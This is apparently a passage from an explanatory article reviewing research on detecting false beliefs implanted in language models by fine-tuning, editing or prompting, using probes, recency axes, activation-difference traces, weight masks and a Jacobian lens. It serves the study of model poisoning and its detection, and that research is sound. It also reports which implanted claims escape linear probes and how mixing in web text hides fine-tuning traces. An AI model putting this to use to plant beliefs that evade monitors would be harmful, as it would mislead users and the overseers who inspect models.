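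The result for prompting shows that this test is easy to pass. A prompt changes no weights, and the models often abandoned prompted claims when another model argued against them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes. The probe may instead be responding to whatever the current text treats as true. In either case, a claim can pass the test without resembling pretrained knowledge in other ways.

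### A search for any difference

A stricter test is to train the probe on the implanted claims themselves. Slocum and colleagues call this adversarial probing because the training searches for any direction in the activations that separates implanted false claims from true ones.

The researchers used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the same model, with 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact. They also tested 20 facts they had not implanted, for a total of 60 subjects. They trained a probe at layer 15 on true and false statements about 59 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. The probe could therefore recognize a false claim only by something the claim shared with other false claims.

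The probes identified most of the implanted false claims as false, but they failed on all the After Knowledge Cutoff claims and on three of the five Before Knowledge Cutoff claims that the researchers had implanted by fine-tuning. According to Slocum and colleagues, linear probes cannot distinguish these claims from genuine knowledge.

That description is a little strong. The probes covered only one layer and had to use a direction that also worked for other subjects, so these claims could still differ from genuine knowledge in a way specific to them, in another layer, or in a way no linear probe can detect. The model also had no information that contradicted the claims about events after the cutoff, so it is unsurprising that they passed.

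The implanted true facts are an important control because, without them, a probe could succeed by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents or that the model had learned it recently. When the researchers left these facts out, the probes caught more of the Before Knowledge Cutoff claims, but two of the five still passed as true to a substantial degree, as did all the After Knowledge Cutoff claims.

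To find out what such a probe detects, the researchers broke its direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into many specific features. Some features were about false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal rather than surprising. The synthetic documents use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, probably because they present unexpected claims as discoveries. The probe may therefore have picked out some claims by the style of the documents the model learned them from, which wouldn't mean that the model disbelieved them.

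### Decoding when the model learned something

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked directly for signs in a model's internal states of how recently it had learned a fact. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when someone was born or what they did. They replaced every name with an alias, either a random string such as "sjdhf" or a phrase such as "prickly cyan mouse", so the model couldn't use what it had learned about the person in pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another, making five passes through each.

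After training, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model about each alias in a form absent from the training data, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the vector at the last token, before any answer. They averaged these vectors within each of the six groups and drew an axis through the averages for the groups trained first and last. All six averages lay along this axis in the order of training. Four separate training runs, with different aliases and questions, gave nearly parallel axes. The researchers suspect that this direction already existed in the pretrained model.

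The groups overlap considerably, so the averages alone don't show whether a researcher could tell when the model learned a particular alias. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe on 80% of the aliases from two groups and tested it on the other 20%. The probe distinguished the first group from the last with more than 90% accuracy for random strings and about 80% for more natural phrases. Groups closer together in training were harder to tell apart. The signal was strongest from layer 8 upwards, at the end of the alias and at the last token of the question.

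Probe accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the model had trained on all groups mixed from the start, when it had not been fine-tuned, or when the researchers shuffled the labels. Probes also distinguished the groups in Llama 3.1 8B trained with LoRA, with about 85% accuracy, and in three Qwen2.5 models.

The probe might have detected something simpler, such as longer vectors or more confident predictions for recent aliases. To check, the researchers chose probe training data in which both groups had matching distributions of six activation statistics, including vector length. Compared with removing the same amount of data at random, this lowered accuracy at only two of the last ten token positions. Matching seven measures of the model's output scores, such as entropy, affected the same two positions. Measures based on text the model generated from each position explained at most a few more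 percentage points of accuracy.

### What the recency signal measures

Training on an earlier group again moved that group's average to the recent end of the axis, so the signal doesn't record when the model first saw an alias. It also reflects more than the latest exposure. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, the model had seen every group equally recently, yet the probe still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy for the random strings. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of five also moved that group's average further towards the recent end.

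The axis that separates aliases the model has seen from those it has never seen also puts the groups in order. The signal may therefore be related to some form of familiarity or confidence that the controls missed.

The result is hard to apply to pretrained facts. Every group in the experiment was fine-tuned, so the probe compared earlier with later fine-tuning. Pretrained facts are older than fine-tuned ones, but the model has usually seen them far more often, and these two differences would shift a fact's position on this axis in opposite directions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest using the axis to study the order of pretraining data but leave this to future work.

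The signal also depends more on the subject than on the individual statement. In another experiment, the model saw every alias in both training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe identified which stage a particular question came from with only about 60% accuracy, and this signal disappeared after mixed training.

### How a fact can look both true and recent

A vector of thousands of numbers can represent whether a statement is true and how recently the model learned it along separate directions. Suppose each statement has one score for truth and another for recency. A probe classifies a statement as true if the probe's output is positive.

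| Statement | Truth | Recency | Probe that uses truth only | Probe that uses truth − recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, true | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pretrained, false | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Implanted, true | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Implanted, false | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

An ordinary truth probe is trained only on pretrained facts, which vary little in how recently the model learned them, so training doesn't teach the probe to use recency. It therefore classifies an implanted false claim as true. A probe that lowers the truth score of recently learned claims correctly classifies the implanted claim as false, but it also classifies an implanted true fact as false. Including implanted true facts in the training data therefore stops a probe from treating recency as a sign of falsehood.

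In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, however, the claims about events after the cutoff passed the test even without this control. This may be because signs of recency are mainly in the model's representation of the subject. Both answers to a question about Indonesia and BRICS have the same subject, so these signs would affect both equally and wouldn't help a probe choose between them. If so, a claim can be indistinguishable from a true one in this test even when its subject is still recognizably new.

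### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also change a model's activations when it reads text unrelated to the new facts. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false claims from synthetic documents, with the originals. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of web text and calculated the average difference between their middle-layer activations, δ, at each of the first five tokens.

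To see what δ represented, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model turn a vector into words. For a model trained on the cake-baking claim, the top words included "Culinary" and "scientific". When they added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, the output resembled a baking manual.

They also gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the general topic for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces were still readable when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with its base model, although that difference also included all the changes from post-training.

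The likely cause is that every document in such a dataset shares a topic. The model can then predict the documents better by representing that topic all the time, including when it reads something else. The researchers tested this by removing the fine-tuned model's change along δ:

h_new = h_ft − δ · [δ·(h_ft − h_base)] / ‖δ‖²

Here h_ft and h_base are the fine-tuned and original models' vectors for the same token. This intervention made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, as the explanation implies. The Gemma model got slightly worse on web text, but by about as much as when the researchers used unrelated directions.

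If a shared topic causes the trace, mixing in other text should weaken it. Adding one web text for every ten synthetic documents reduced the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agent on average no longer identified even the general topic. In Llama 3.2 1B, the one-in-ten mix already reduced the trace to the level of the original model, but the model also learned the false claims less well. This trade-off was much smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, though some relevant words remained readable in Qwen.

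These traces therefore seem to come from narrow training data rather than from late learning itself. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. Detecting a trace also requires a copy of the original model, and the trace shows the topic of the fine-tuning, not which facts are new.

Slocum and colleagues usually trained on equal amounts of web text and synthetic documents, but they left out the web text for the model with 40 implanted facts to save computation. This may have made the implanted facts easier for the adversarial probes to detect, although training on 40 different subjects is much less narrow than training on one.

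### Marks left by editing

Edited facts can be easier to recognize, depending on the editing method. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) compares ROME, MEMIT, MALMEN and MEND in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. MALMEN and MEND both use a second network to compute the weight changes. The researchers made 1,000 edits in each setting, kept those that also worked with a paraphrased prompt, and recorded the last layer's output vector at the last token.

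They then looked for a single direction that separates edited from unedited facts. Before editing, the two sets overlapped. ROME edits separated them clearly and MEMIT edits less so, but the sets still overlapped after MEND or MALMEN edits. The researchers attribute the separation to the models' high confidence in edited facts. MALMEN raised confidence the least. Its edits were also the ones that Wen and Zhang found to last about as well as pretrained facts in Llama 3 8B, so edited facts aren't necessarily fragile or easy to tell from unedited ones.

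The researchers also trained a classifier on these vectors and the model's 1,000 highest output probabilities. It needed little training data and worked on models whose edits it hadn't seen. The researchers did not test facts learned by fine-tuning.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that ROME and MEMIT edits also have something in common in the weights. They trained a single mask K, with a 0 or 1 for every weight in an edited matrix, to undo many different edits:

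W_masked = W_edited ∘ K

A 0 in the mask removes a weight completely. The mask was trained to make the model prefer the original answer again while removing few weights and leaving other predictions unchanged. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the weights in the edited matrix restored the preference for the original answer in 82% of edits that were not in the mask's training data. For MEMIT, removing 4.5% of the weights in one edited matrix did so in 74%. In two newer models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, the success rate on new edits was between 68% and 79%. The new edits involved the same ten relations as the training edits, so it isn't clear that the mask would work for other kinds of fact.

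The edits can't have erased the original answers, since one mask can bring back so many of them. Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit produces an unusually strong signal, which draws the attention of later layers away from the original fact. GPT-2 XL assigned the answer an average probability of 4.5% for the original facts and 87% for the facts that ROME had written. Applying the mask during editing lowered the edits' success rate from 98% to 38%, which suggests that edits depend on this signal. However, the signal's unusual strength results from how ROME and MEMIT write facts, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily produce it.

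### Looking for words of doubt

A model could repeat a claim while representing it internally as false. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for signs of this with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a vector from the middle of a model into words. For each layer l they fitted a matrix J_l that approximates how a change in that layer's vector h_l changes the final vector. The scores for the vocabulary are then

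scores = U · norm(J_l h_l)

where norm is the model's final rescaling and U is the table that turns a final vector into word scores. They fitted the lens to the original Qwen3-8B (36 layers) on 24 general texts. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged this count over layers 16–28.

The experiment compared three kinds of model. The first was the original model, and the second had learned a single false claim from 10,000 synthetic documents. The third had trained on documents about 1,025 facts, with a marked field before each document stating its fact. This training was meant to make the model believe any claim that later appeared in the field. The table shows the readings taken just after each model had read a claim in the field.

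| Model | Claim in the prompt | Words of falsity in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on one claim | That claim (false) | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on one claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the field | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the field | False, not in training | 0.013 |

After fine-tuning on a false claim, the model's doubt reading for that claim was no higher than the original model's for true claims. Its readings still indicated doubt about other false claims, but less than the original model's did, so fine-tuning may also have made it somewhat less sceptical in general. The models trained to believe the field also had lower readings for false statements outside it, at 0.31 to 0.34 compared with 1.74 for the original model.

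Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model in case fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that the original lens no longer worked. The results hardly changed. They also compared the readings with how often a model kept to a claim after a user had twice said it was wrong. The original model did so in 0.6% of conversations and the model trained to believe the field did so in 47%, which agrees with the lens readings. Within that trained model, though, the reading for a claim didn't predict whether the model would keep to it (correlation 0.03).

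The adversarial probe separated most fine-tuned false claims from true ones, but it could have used any difference between them, including the surprised tone of the documents. The lens detects only words about falsity, so the two results may not conflict. A model may well represent a claim as unusual or new without representing it as false.

### Whether the model uses these marks

A probe may detect information that the model never uses, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to output which of two training stages it had learned about an alias in. Its answers were correct for 79.8% of aliases held out of this fine-tuning. This shows that the model can use the information, but only after being trained to do so, and the researchers don't claim that it uses the information when answering ordinary questions.

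It is also unclear which belief a probe should find. The model that Slocum and colleagues taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Smith and colleagues suggest that in the worst case there may be no definite answer to what a current language model believes. They recommend changing the situation in controlled ways and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

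Intervening on the activations gives more direct evidence that a model uses the information in them. Removing the topic trace made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents, so the models do use that trace. To test recency in a similar way, researchers could teach a model one answer to a question and, in a later training stage, a conflicting answer. They would then shift the vector at the subject along the recency axis and check which answer the model gives, using random shifts of the same size as a control. If only the recency shift changed the answer, the model would be using its record of when it learned something to decide between conflicting facts.
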